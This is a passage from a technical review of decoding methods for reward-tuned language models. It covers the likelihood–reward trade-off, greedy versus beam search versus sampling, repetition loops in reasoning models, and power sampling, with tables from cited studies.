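Tan and colleagues attribute the negative correlation to a general property of tuned models. Their proposition concerns a corpus of $N$ texts drawn independently from a tuned model that matches the reward-tilted distribution. With high probability, the average prior log-probability and the average reward add up to nearly a constant:

$$\Pr\left(\left|\,C+\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(y_n)+\frac{1}{\beta N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}r(y_n)\right|<\varepsilon\right)\geq 1-\frac{V}{N\varepsilon^2}$$

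Here $C$ is the tuned model's entropy minus $\log Z$, and $V$ is the variance of a single text's surprisal under the tuned model. The proof applies Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to fall from its expected value. If the sum is nearly constant, a corpus whose average log-probability is 1 nat lower should have an average reward about $\beta$ higher. Tan and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between probability and quality.

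The proposition is correct, but it doesn't establish a trade-off among such corpora. By the law of large numbers, the average log-probability and the average reward each converge to their expected values as the corpus grows, so their sum converges too, whether or not the two trade off. If the log-probabilities of single texts have a standard deviation of 50 nats, the average over 200,000 independent texts has a standard deviation of only 0.11 nats, which leaves almost no variation for reward to compensate for.

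The small variation that remains doesn't have to form a trade-off either. If each corpus contains $N$ independent texts from one model, the covariance and both variances of the corpus averages are proportional to $1/N$, so $N$ cancels and the averages have the same Pearson correlation as single texts. If the correlation is positive for single texts, it is also positive for the averages. Simpson's paradox, in which the correlation reverses, can appear only when the corpora are drawn from different distributions.

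Tan and colleagues also report a toy experiment with 1,000 artificial objects in place of texts, in which a corpus's average log-probability and average reward had a correlation of −0.92. They deliberately built corpora with a wide range of average log-probabilities, then fitted the trend to those whose average surprisal was typical for the tuned model. The sum of the two averages was nearly the same in all of those corpora, so when one was higher, the other had to be lower. The experiment confirms the arithmetic, but ordinary sampling would almost never produce such a wide range of averages.

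The 25 schemes draw from different distributions, a case the proposition doesn't cover. A sampler with a lower temperature or a truncated vocabulary has its own expected log-probability and expected reward. The proof doesn't show that these two values have the same sum for every sampler, which would put all the samplers on one line.

Tan and colleagues recognise that the constant must stay the same, so they correct the altered samples with a Metropolis–Hastings procedure. The procedure goes through a scheme's texts in random order and accepts or rejects each one according to how much the altered sampler over-represents it. In the long run, this should reproduce the tuned model's original distribution.

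If the correction fully worked, all 25 schemes would have the same expected averages. The large differences between schemes suggest that the correction was incomplete. If so, the proposition does not explain the differences. One likely reason is that the procedure could only reuse 2,000 texts per scheme, and a truncated sampler never generates some of the texts that the tuned model can. The correlation of −0.93 is therefore an observation about one model, its reward and these samplers.

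A repeat of the experiment on a model trained with DPO gave a correlation of −0.97. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the reward was the model's own implicit reward. The formula for that reward divides by the prior probability, which in itself favours a negative correlation with prior likelihood.

Their statement about nucleus sampling also conflicts with their general finding. They report that, at temperature 1, every altered sampler produced higher average log-probability and lower average reward than ancestral sampling. A threshold of 0.90 removes more tokens than one of 0.95, so it should lower the average reward further. But they write that 0.95 had the lower reward, and call this expected. Either they swapped the two thresholds or this pair is an exception to the trend, so the statement is not a sound basis for choosing a threshold.

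### A test protocol

The following test checks whether likelihood is a useful guide to quality for a particular model and task.

1. Collect at least 200 prompts from the intended use, and draw 32 complete answers to each from the tuned model at temperature 1 without truncation. Record each answer's total log-probability under that same model. If likelihood and quality were unrelated, the average within-prompt correlation would have a standard error of about 0.013. Using 800 prompts with eight answers each requires the same 6,400 grades and is almost as precise, and it covers more of the task.

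2. Grade the answers with a measure that had no part in the reward. Exact checks are best where they exist, such as known answers or program tests. Otherwise, use people who cannot see the likelihoods or the reward scores. A second reward model trained on the same comparisons may share the first one's errors. It's still worth recording the original reward, because a likelihood that tracks the reward but not the independent grades is a warning of reward over-optimisation.

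3. Calculate the rank correlation between log-probability and quality separately for each prompt, then average across prompts. Exclude prompts whose answers all have the same grade, and report how many there were. Resample whole prompts to get a confidence interval, because answers to the same prompt are not independent evidence about the task.

If answers are graded only as right or wrong, the highest possible rank correlation depends on the share $s$ of right answers. Zenn and Geiping give the limit as $\sqrt{0.5}\approx0.71$, but for large samples it is $\sqrt{3s(1-s)}$, which is 0.87 when half the answers are right and 0.52 when 90% are. A simpler measure is the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer is more probable. Whatever the value of $s$, this measure is 50% when there is no relationship and 100% when the ranking is perfect.

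4. Control for length within each prompt. Let $L$ be log-probability, $Q$ quality and $T$ the number of tokens. The partial correlation estimates the relationship between $L$ and $Q$ with the effect of $T$ removed:

$$\rho_{LQ\cdot T}=\frac{\rho_{LQ}-\rho_{LT}\,\rho_{QT}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{LT}^2)(1-\rho_{QT}^2)}}$$

For example, suppose longer answers are better ($\rho_{QT}=0.4$) and less probable ($\rho_{LT}=-0.8$), and the raw correlation between likelihood and quality is −0.2. The partial correlation is then about +0.22. An ordinary search would favour short, poor answers, but a search among answers of similar length might work well. The formula assumes roughly linear relationships between the ranks, so comparing only pairs of similar length is a useful check. Length normalisation does not fully control for length, since the average per token can itself change with length.

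5. Run the decoders under consideration on the same prompts and grade their outputs in the same way. Choose each decoder's settings on half the prompts and compare quality on the other half. This step is necessary even when the within-prompt correlation is clearly positive, because a search can return outputs, such as an empty answer, that are too rare to appear among 32 samples.

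## Choosing between greedy decoding, beam search and sampling after reward training

Developers who run several decoders on a reward-tuned model often get nearly the same score from all of them. Reward training tends to move probability onto the most probable token at each step, so the decoders have fewer chances to differ. The largest exceptions are reasoning models, which can repeat themselves endlessly under greedy decoding.

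### How sharpening brings decoders together

Suppose the most probable token has the same probability at each of 100 steps. If that probability is 0.9, about 1 in 38,000 random samples matches the greedy output. At 0.99, 37% of samples match it, and at 0.999, 90% do.

Beam search returns the same output as greedy decoding when the top token has probability 0.99 at every step. Replacing one token divides the sequence probability by at least 99. Even if every later token then became certain, an output of about 100 tokens would regain at most a factor of 2.7. The greedy output is therefore the most probable one, and the rest of the beam tends to fill with versions that differ from it by a word or two.

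If the greedy output's sequence probability exceeds 0.5 under the unmodified model, it is the most probable output, and a random sample will match it more than half the time. Long outputs rarely exceed 0.5 because the probability is divided among many slightly different wordings, so a lower value doesn't mean that the decoders differ in quality.

*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) describes sharpening with a branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens. Aligned models had a lower branching factor than base models. Their performance typically varied by less than 10% between near-greedy settings and high temperatures, while that of base models varied by up to 31%. This comparison, like the earlier one between base and post-trained models, doesn't isolate the effect of a reward.

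*EVALOOOP* (2025) counted how many rounds of writing and summarising code 13 models could sustain. Over five runs, greedy decoding averaged 6.38 rounds and temperature sampling 6.37, but averaging over 13 models can hide cases where some did better with greedy decoding and others with sampling.

Reward training doesn't sharpen every step either, as Wang and colleagues found at the forks in their model's reasoning.

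### Two studies in which the decoders nearly agreed

The clearest before-and-after measurements come from rewards that a program computes, not from learned reward models.

In *On the Feasibility and Opportunity of Autoregressive 3D Object Detection*, Huang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) built a model that reads a laser scan of a street and lists the objects in it, describing each object's class, position, size, orientation and velocity in ten tokens. The reward measured how well the predicted boxes overlapped the true ones. Training had no KL penalty. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of real objects found.

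| Decoder | F1 before reward training | F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling (p = 0.95, k = 50) | 61.9 | 65.8 |
| Greedy decoding | 65.8 | 66.7 |
| Beam search, width 4 | 66.1 | 66.7 |

The gap between the best and worst decoder shrank from 4.2 points to 0.9. Random samples improved the most, and after training they scored the same as greedy decoding had before training. The best score from any decoder rose by only 0.6 points. Huang and colleagues attribute the tie between greedy decoding and beam search to sharpening, which they say made the beams collapse onto similar outputs. This is plausible, but they report only detection scores, not how similar the beams were.

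In *GrammarRL*, Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026) studied outputs that must follow a strict format. At each step, a grammar removes the invalid tokens and the decoder chooses among the rest. Greedy decoding is risky in this setting. In one of their examples, the model's most probable next words are "great" and "huge", but the grammar allows neither. Greedy decoding then picks "real", which leads to "real disaster" when the right answer is "major success". Beam search can recover from such a choice.

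Their reward came from a frozen copy of the model. It combined the average log-probability of the output given the input with that of the input given the output, so an output had to be both plausible and informative to score well. They trained Llama models of three sizes on three tasks: finding names in news text (CoNLL), translating English into written labels for sign language signs (Gloss), and classifying scientific abstracts (WoS). The table gives beam search's lead over greedy decoding, in hundredths of F1 or BLEU.

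| Task | Before training: 1B, 3B, 8B | After training: 1B, 3B, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| CoNLL | +15.5, +13.8, +10.5 | +2.0, +2.3, +1.4 |
| Gloss | +4.8, +3.5, +2.1 | −2.9, −1.5, −0.9 |
| WoS | +0.1, +1.5, +3.4 | −0.3, +0.9, +0.7 |

On CoNLL, beam search raised the untuned 1B model's F1 from 0.435 to 0.590, but raised the trained model's only from 0.578 to 0.598. On Gloss, it lowered the trained 1B model's score from 0.570 to 0.541. Tuccio and colleagues suggest that training had made the model more likely to choose beginnings that lead to good outputs, leaving less for beam search to correct.

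Their training method may explain part of this convergence. Each group of training outputs contained three random samples and the best output from a beam search, so training could directly raise the probability of what beam search finds. Ordinary training on samples lacks this direct effect. Widening the beam from 3 to 10 during training cut the Gloss score from 0.570 to 0.470, so a stronger search was not always better.

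On CoNLL, the untuned 8B model with beam search scored 0.857, higher than the trained model with either greedy decoding (0.787) or beam search (0.801). The reward seems to be the cause. Training on the output-given-input part of the reward alone gave 0.861 with greedy decoding, and training on the other part alone gave 0.597. A computed reward can therefore also favour the wrong outputs, and neither greedy decoding nor beam search made up for this here.

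### A reasoning model that needed sampling

In *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts*, Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2026) found a case where the decoder mattered much more than the training. They compared ways to choose training problems for two models with 1.5 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-Math and a DeepSeek-R1 distilled model, which was trained to imitate the long reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The reward was an automatic check of the final answer.

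Jiang and colleagues tested every trained model on six mathematics benchmarks, once with greedy decoding and once with four samples per problem at temperature 0.6. For Qwen2.5-Math, the two averages never differed by more than 1.7 points. For the distilled model, greedy decoding scored 12 to 18 points lower in nearly every comparison, and 10.5 points lower after training on the full data. They attribute this gap to endless repetition.

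The distilled model already had this problem before reward training, when it scored 53.6% with sampling and 38.7% with greedy decoding. Training on sampled answers improved both scores, but the average gap after training was still close to the original 14.9 points.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the token limits differed. According to the paper's appendix, sampled answers were limited to 32,768 tokens and greedy ones to 12,288. A longer limit would help greedy answers that were merely long, but not those stuck in a loop.

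How often a model loops doesn't by itself predict the gap between greedy decoding and sampling either, because a loop lowers accuracy only on problems the model would otherwise have solved. Before reward training, 22.5% of the distilled model's greedy answers to the training problems and 21.3% of Qwen2.5-Math's ended in word-for-word repetition. Yet the untuned Qwen2.5-Math scored 2.9 points higher with greedy decoding than with sampling.

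### How repetition loops form

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models on competition mathematics. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same run of 30 tokens at least 20 times. All the models looped at low temperatures, and looping became rarer as temperature rose. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, while QwQ-32B, the larger model it had learned from, looped in 4%. The small model looped on hard problems in 51% of its answers and on easy ones in 13%.

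Pipis and colleagues blame the looping on errors in what the small model learned rather than on greedy decoding alone, which should make the two models loop about equally often. In a test that supports this explanation, they had the larger model continue a small model's answer from just before the loop began, also with greedy decoding. The larger model made progress without looping.

They describe two ways such errors produce loops. In one, the useful next step is hard to identify and an easy step goes in circles. Suppose that the training data take the useful step with probability $1-p$ and restate an earlier fact with probability $p$. If the model can't tell which of $n$ possible steps is the useful one, the best it can do is give each of them

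$$\frac{1-p}{n}$$

while restating keeps its full probability $p$. With $p=0.3$ and $n=5$, each candidate step gets 0.14 and restating gets 0.3. Greedy decoding therefore restates the fact, although the training data moved forward 70% of the time.

They reproduced this with a small network that had to find its way through a graph where one junction led to five paths. Greedy decoding reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, worse than the 20% expected from guessing a path, because the network kept returning to the start. When the training data also included visits to wrong paths, sampling at temperature 1 succeeded 72% of the time. Randomness got the network out of the loop, but the network had not learned the way, and its routes averaged 67 tokens, compared with 25 for a perfect learner.

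Loops can also form when several choices are about equally good. In a second version of the task, the five paths appeared equally often in the training data. The trained network still gave some paths slightly higher probabilities, and these differences persisted, with the same path ranked first on 80% of consecutive visits to the junction. Greedy decoding followed the same wrong paths repeatedly and succeeded 44% of the time. Sampling succeeded about 99% of the time, with routes about as short as a perfect learner's. Raising the temperature therefore works well when the learned errors are small but poorly when they are large.

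Once a loop has started, each repetition makes another more probable. Adding one looping example per thousand to the graph training data drove the probability of another repetition towards 1. Jiang and colleagues measured a related effect in Qwen2.5-Math by removing the question and recalculating each token's log-probability. This changed the log-probability by 0.10 on average before a loop but by only 0.001 inside one, where the model was predicting almost entirely from its own repeated text.

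### Why training on samples can leave the greedy output untested

Reinforcement learning usually samples outputs from the model at a fixed temperature, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. It never scores outputs that it doesn't sample, and the greedy output can be one of them.

For example, suppose a model has solved a problem and at each step either checks its work again, with probability 0.55, or gives the answer, with probability 0.45. At temperature 1 it checks 1.2 times on average, and it makes 20 checks in a row only once in about 156,000 attempts. Nearly all the training samples finish and earn the reward, so training is unlikely to change these probabilities much. Greedy decoding always chooses to check again because that is the more probable option, so it never gives the answer.

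If the probabilities stayed fixed, sampling at any temperature above zero would eventually end the loop. At a temperature of 0.1, the model would check about seven times on average. In practice, each repetition can make the next one more likely, so a low temperature may not end the loop before the token limit.

Su, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding*, describe the general problem as a mismatch between training and use, since developers train with one decoder and often change its settings afterwards. They don't measure the harm this mismatch causes, because they kept the language model's weights fixed and trained a small network to choose the decoder. Choosing a temperature for each token improved single-answer accuracy on the MATH benchmark by up to 10.2% over the best fixed setting, so even a well-chosen fixed temperature is a compromise. Choosing one decoder per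 prompt gained 2–3%.

### Models tuned on human preferences

There is less evidence for learned preference rewards. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) compared models that summarise Reddit posts, including one trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and one trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO). PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for training on such rewards, samples outputs from the model and scores them with a reward model. As the sampling temperature fell, the DPO model did better and the PPO model did worse. The paper's explanation is that the PPO model was probably trained at temperature 1.

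This fits the account of mismatched decoders, but each model was scored by how often its summaries beat those of other models, so the PPO model's win rate could also have fallen because the other models improved more at low temperatures. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) tested how well four models followed instructions and found that a middle temperature worked better than greedy decoding or a high temperature. The paper did not isolate the effect of a reward.

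Agreement between decoders can also mislead developers when the reward is learned. In the earlier example with one wrongly scored output, lowering $\beta$ to 0.5 gave that output 95% of the probability. Greedy decoding, beam search and sampling could then all return it, and their agreement would show only that the distribution was sharp.

### What developers recommend

Developers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1 for reasoning models, to avoid loops and encourage exploration, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), which cites DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI.

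The advice for Alibaba's Qwen models shows how much the details vary. AlphaNeural's *Qwen3.5 9B* reproduces the recommended settings for one model, and the hosting company Doubleword repeats Qwen's suggestions for a larger one. DeepInfra's *Qwen3.5 2B* lists the settings used for most of a small model's published benchmark scores. "Thinking" means the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

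| Model and use | Temperature | Top-p | Presence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking, general tasks | 1.0 | 0.95 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 to 2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, most benchmarks, thinking | 0.6 | 0.95 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, most benchmarks, not thinking | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

All four settings also use top-k sampling with k = 20, and none is greedy. PhilippeEiffel pointed out in *Inconsistent parameters recommendation* that the model card for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B recommends different settings in two places.

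A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of every token that has already appeared. A penalty of 1.5 divides a repeated token's odds against a new token by about 4.5. If "check again" has probability 0.55 and only its first token has appeared before, the penalty lowers that probability to 0.21. But if a loop has already pushed the next token's probability to 0.99999, the odds against leaving the loop are still about 22,000 to 1 after the penalty. The penalty is therefore more useful for preventing loops than for ending them. According to Doubleword, Qwen warns that a high penalty can make the model mix languages and perform slightly worse.

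### When greedy decoding is the better choice

Greedy decoding suits short answers with one correct form, such as a category, a name or a set of coordinates. If the whole answer is one token, greedy decoding returns the model's most probable answer, which is the best choice when only an exact match counts. This argument is weaker when the model reasons before answering, because greedy decoding then follows a single line of reasoning, which may not lead to the answer the model reaches most often.

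Greedy decoding also takes less computation than beam search, which Tuccio and colleagues estimate needs about three times as much at width 3. Huang and colleagues made greedy decoding their default because it was the simplest method and performed about as well as the others. But the saving can disappear if the model gets stuck in loops, repeating itself. In the untuned models that Jiang and colleagues used, loops accounted for 32% to 42% of all the tokens that greedy decoding generated.

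Greedy decoding is also repeatable, which is why *EVALOOOP* used it. A developer who changes a prompt can see the effect without random variation between runs. Sampling with a fixed random seed offers much of the same benefit. Neither method is perfectly repeatable on every system, because small rounding differences between machines can change the choice between two nearly tied tokens. A repeatable score can still misrepresent a model, as it did for the distilled one.

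### Comparing decoders fairly

A fair comparison scores sampling by its average accuracy over several samples per prompt. Counting a prompt as solved if any of four samples is right favours sampling, because it gives sampling four attempts and greedy decoding only one. Using one answer per prompt is also noisy on a small benchmark. With 30 problems and a true accuracy of 30%, the standard error is about 8 points. Extra samples reduce only part of that error, so the comparison also needs a large set of prompts.

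Repeating the training run is just as important. Tuccio and colleagues trained each configuration once and tested it on ten random test sets, so their error bars leave out the variation between training runs. Jiang and colleagues trained with four random seeds. For the distilled model, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.4 to 1.7 points with sampling and 2.0 to 9.6 with greedy decoding, partly because the sampling scores were averaged over four samples per problem. The decoder also changed which training method looked best. When each of four methods selected 4% of the training problems, Jiang and colleagues' method ranked first with sampling and third with greedy decoding.

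Equal compute means giving each decoder the same number of generated tokens, including those generated in loops. The comparison for a beam of width 4 should therefore be a vote among about four samples, not a single sample. More compute doesn't guarantee a better result. With the untuned 1B model on CoNLL, beam search of width 3 scored 0.586, while drawing ten samples and picking the one that best predicted the input scored 0.488.

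All decoders also need the same token limit, and the results should include the share of answers that reached it. If one decoder scores lower mostly because of unfinished answers, the developer should check for repetition loops before concluding that its finished answers are worse. The tests should include the temperature used in reward training, because training scored the model's outputs only at that temperature.

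## Sampling from a sharpened distribution over whole sequences

Greedy decoding and low temperatures sharpen a model's next-token distribution at each step. Another approach sharpens the distribution over complete outputs, so each output gains or loses probability according to its overall likelihood.

### The power distribution

This is the power distribution $p_\alpha$, which appeared earlier in the formula relating accuracy to likelihood:

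$$p_\alpha(y)=\frac{p(y)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'}p(y')^\alpha}$$

At $\alpha=1$ this is ordinary sampling. If one output is three times as probable as another, it becomes 9 times as probable at $\alpha=2$ and 81 times at $\alpha=4$. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, all the probability moves to the mode, so intermediate values fall between ordinary sampling and mode-seeking decoding.

The sharpened distribution is also a reward-tilted distribution. If the reward is $r(y)=\beta(\alpha-1)\log p(y)$, the factor $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ equals $p(y)^{\alpha-1}$, and multiplying it by the prior gives $p(y)^\alpha$. The model's own log-likelihood replaces a learned reward, so sharpening requires no comparison data or training, and there is no reward model to exploit. But where a bad output is more probable than a good one, sharpening increases the bad output's advantage, just as an error in a reward model could.

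The case for using likelihood comes from research on reward training. *Reasoning with Sampling: Your Base Model is Smarter Than You Think* (Karan and Du, 2025) cites studies in which reward-trained models mostly gave answers that were already highly probable under the prior model. When the models had many attempts at each problem, the prior models solved more problems than the trained ones. If reward training mainly concentrates probability on answers that were already probable, sampling from a sharpened prior should bring much of the same benefit.

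### Why low temperature gives a different result

In the earlier toy model, a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities of single tokens, and *a* comes first 69% of the time. The power distribution at $\alpha=2$ squares the probabilities of complete outputs instead, which favors *b* because it leads to one highly probable completion. The six *a* outputs have a total weight of $6\times0.1^2=0.06$ and the *b* output has $0.4^2=0.16$, so *b* comes first 73% of the time.

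Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, express the difference as a correction to low temperature. Under the power distribution, the probability of the next token $y_t$ is proportional to

$$p(y_t\mid y_{<t})^\alpha\;\zeta(y_t),\qquad \zeta(y_t)=\sum_{\text{completions } c}p(c\mid y_{\le t})^\alpha$$

The first factor alone gives low-temperature sampling. The second depends on the completions that can follow $y_t$, and is larger when the probability is concentrated on a few of them. In the toy model, the second factor is $6\times(1/6)^2=1/6$ for *a* and 1 for *b*.

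Their example shows why this might help with reasoning. A model guesses an answer with probability 0.6 or makes a plan with probability 0.4. Guessing gives the right answer 55% of the time, and planning 95%. Ordinary sampling is correct 71% of the time, a temperature of 0.25 raises this to 74%, and the power distribution at $\alpha=4$ raises it to 86%.

However, the example gives each plan only one wording. If the model spread the planned answers evenly over six wordings, each would be much less probable than a guess, and accuracy at $\alpha=4$ would fall to 69%. Look-ahead favours certainty about the exact text to come, which helps only if good reasoning has fewer probable wordings than bad reasoning.

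### Cutting, regenerating and accepting

Direct sampling from the power distribution is infeasible because the sum in its denominator covers every possible output. Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which compares two outputs at a time, so the sum cancels. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at temperature $1/\alpha$.
2. The sampler picks a cut point uniformly at random anywhere in the text so far. It keeps everything before the cut and has the model regenerate the rest at the same temperature.
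3. The sampler replaces the old text $y$ with the new text $y'$ with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\;\left(\frac{p(y')}{p(y)}\right)^{\alpha}\frac{q(y\mid y')}{q(y'\mid y)}\right\}$$

where $q(y'\mid y)$ is the probability of proposing $y'$ from $y$. The first ratio favours more probable text, and the second corrects for some texts being easier to propose than others. If the sampler rejects the new text, it keeps the old one.

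4. After ten rounds of steps 2 and 3, the model adds another block. This continues until the answer ends or reaches 3,072 tokens.

In the toy model at $\alpha=2$, suppose the current text is one of the *a* outputs and the cut falls before the first token. The model proposes the *b* output with probability 0.308 and the current *a* output with probability 0.115. The acceptance ratio is $(0.4/0.1)^2\times0.115/0.308=6$, so the sampler always accepts a move to *b* and accepts the reverse move one time in six. If every cut fell before the first token, the share of *b* would rise from 31% to 49% after one round and 73% after ten.

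With real text, the guarantee holds only as the number of rounds grows without limit, and the number needed to come close can be enormous. The number of tokens generated also grows with the square of the answer's length, because each new block adds ten rounds, each of which rewrites half the text so far on average. Karan and Du estimate that a 679-token answer, their average on one benchmark, takes 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Their approximation drops a term that adds another 2.5, so the true multiple is more than 11.

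### Comparison with reward-trained models

Karan and Du compared their sampler at $\alpha=4$ with models trained by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to the same problem against one another. The training used mathematics problems and an automatic check of the final answer. All figures are the percentage of single answers that were correct.

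| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 (mathematics) | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval (programming) | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA (science) | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
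| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

Power sampling beat ordinary sampling by an average of 20.7 points, but low temperature alone accounts for 14.1 of them. The remaining 6.6 points may be an overestimate. When Zhou and colleagues ran the same sampler on the same models and benchmarks, with slightly different settings, its average lead over low temperature was 2.4 points, and it was just behind on GPQA with all three models. Zenn and Geiping tested two approximate power samplers in their comparison of decoders and found no reliable gain over a temperature of 0.25.

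Power sampling compares well with GRPO partly because the GRPO models were trained only on mathematics. In that subject, GRPO beat power sampling by more than 3 points on both Qwen models. Its losses on programming are little evidence of how a model trained with a reward for working code would perform, especially since GRPO made Phi worse at programming. Power sampling also used far more computation per answer. Ji and colleagues found that a majority vote over 16 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 78.9% on MATH500, slightly above the GRPO model's single answers.

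None of these rewards was learned from human preferences. The closest test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model judges general helpfulness. Power sampling scored higher than GRPO on all three models, but on Phi, low-temperature sampling scored 18.2 and power sampling 17.7.

Power sampling's advantage in diversity is clearer. On MATH500, Karan and Du counted a problem as solved if any of $k$ samples was right. GRPO's advantage disappeared as $k$ grew, while power sampling stayed ahead of the prior model until the two converged at large $k$. Ji and colleagues drew eight answers to each of 100 problems and measured a duplicate rate of 58.3% at low temperature, 62.5% with their own power sampler and 83.3% with GRPO.

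### Cheaper and wider searches

Ji and colleagues replace the rounds of rewriting with a direct estimate of the look-ahead factor $\zeta$. In their experiments, the model generated eight candidate continuations at each stage, then eight further continuations, called rollouts, from each candidate. For each candidate, the sampler averaged the rollouts' probabilities raised to the power $\alpha-1$. It used these averages to weight the candidates and drew one at random according to the weights. A statistical correction, the jackknife, reduces the bias that comes from dividing one estimate by another. Leaving it out lowered accuracy by 4.3% on average.

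With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, this took 0.22 minutes per problem, compared with 2.5 for Karan and Du's sampler, and accuracy was about the same. The rollouts can run in parallel, whereas each round of rewriting has to wait for the previous one. But when Zhou and colleagues implemented the rollout method themselves, it was the slowest sampler they tested, taking nearly twice as long as the others. The tenfold speedup therefore depends heavily on the implementation.

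Zhou and colleagues keep the rewriting but choose the cuts differently. Karan and Du's sampler makes 40 cuts for a 768-token answer. If the first six tokens settle the answer's basic approach, on average only 0.65 of those cuts fall early enough to change it. Zhou's sampler chooses each cut with probability proportional to the fourth power of the jump in next-token entropy at that position, and adjusts the acceptance rule to keep the target distribution the same. Zhou and colleagues prove that, in an idealised tree of solutions, the number of rounds needed grows with the number of decisions in an answer rather than its length in tokens.

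In a paired comparison across two models and three benchmarks, the new cuts were significantly better than uniform cuts in two of six cases. The largest gain was from 72.1% to 78.3%, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500. The new cuts were slightly worse in one case, but not significantly.

*Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (Theodoropoulos, Jiang et al., 2026) runs several chains at different powers. Low-power chains change their answers easily, while high-power chains tend to keep probable ones. At intervals, neighbouring chains may swap answers. If two chains have powers 2 and 4, they always swap when the power-2 chain's answer is more probable. When that answer is 0.5 nats less probable, they swap with probability $e^{-(4-2)\times0.5}\approx37\%$. Good answers from the low-power chains can therefore reach the highest-power chain, which supplies the final output.

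They also found a fault in Karan and Du's implementation. When an answer ended early, later rounds regenerated it only up to its current length, so it could become shorter but never longer. This sampler doesn't converge to the power distribution. The new method lets every regeneration continue up to a fixed maximum length.

With Qwen3-8B and the same number of generated tokens, the linked chains beat a single chain by 1.0 to 3.5 points on four benchmarks. Chains that swapped also beat the same number of separate chains by 1.3 to 2.6 points across two models, although the two versions chose their final answers by different rules. Some of these gaps are small, since 3 points on the 60 problems of the AIME benchmark is fewer than two problems. Four chains also needed 3.7 times as much memory for cached computations as one.

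### Do the samplers reach their target?

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss argued in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (October 2026) that existing samplers do not reach the power distribution with realistic amounts of computation. In their view, the samplers work by searching for probable answers, which doesn't require an accurate sample from any particular distribution.

They examined three samplers. When they ran Karan and Du's method for 400 rounds at high powers, it accepted new text almost entirely based on the text's likelihood, then stayed in one high-probability region. This suggests that the method wasn't sampling correctly but doesn't prove it, because a correct sampler of a very concentrated distribution would also reject most proposals. A stronger test would be to start several chains from different answers and check whether they reach the same distribution.

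They object that one rollout tends to dominate each average in Ji and colleagues' method. At $\alpha=4$, a rollout that is 10 nats more probable than another gets $e^{30}$, or about ten trillion, times the other's weight. Long rollouts can differ by much more than 10 nats, so the sampler in effect picks the candidate with the single most probable rollout.

The third sampler was Power-SMC, a particle filtering method by Azizi and colleagues that keeps many partial answers and copies those with high weights. Of 64 partial answers, only about eight still had substantial weight after 64 tokens. By the end, all the answers descended from six distinct beginnings. Changing $\alpha$ hardly affected the likelihood of the results.

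Talwar and colleagues then tried simpler selection methods. One sampled complete answers at temperature 0.25 and returned the answer with the highest average log-probability per token. Another generated 16 answers in parallel and, every 64 tokens, kept the four most probable and copied them. The table shows percent accuracy on MATH500, then GPQA.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct |
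|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.25 | 63.1, 31.4 | 75.4, 35.1 | 41.7, 29.4 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6, 31.9 | 76.9, 35.8 | 46.6, 28.0 |
| Most probable complete answer | 67.2, 32.2 | 77.0, 36.5 | 43.8, 28.7 |
| Repeatedly keeping the top four | 70.0, 29.7 | 76.9, 32.6 | 45.6, 26.5 |
| Fine-tuning towards the power distribution | Failed | 78.4, 41.0 | 43.6, 29.2 |

Keeping the top four came within a point of Power-SMC on MATH500 for every model, which is good evidence that selection explains Power-SMC's gains there. But the comparison doesn't include Karan and Du's sampler, so the evidence against that method comes from the 400-round test.

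The last row tests whether the power distribution is a good target. Talwar and colleagues fine-tuned each model with its own log-likelihood as the reward, so perfect training would produce the power distribution. This gave the best scores on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but did worse than Power-SMC on MATH500 with Phi. According to the paper's text, selecting the most probable answer beat fine-tuning on GPQA, but the paper's scores show the opposite. The training loss shows whether a model is moving towards the power distribution but not how far from it the model remains, so these scores may differ from those of the exact power distribution.

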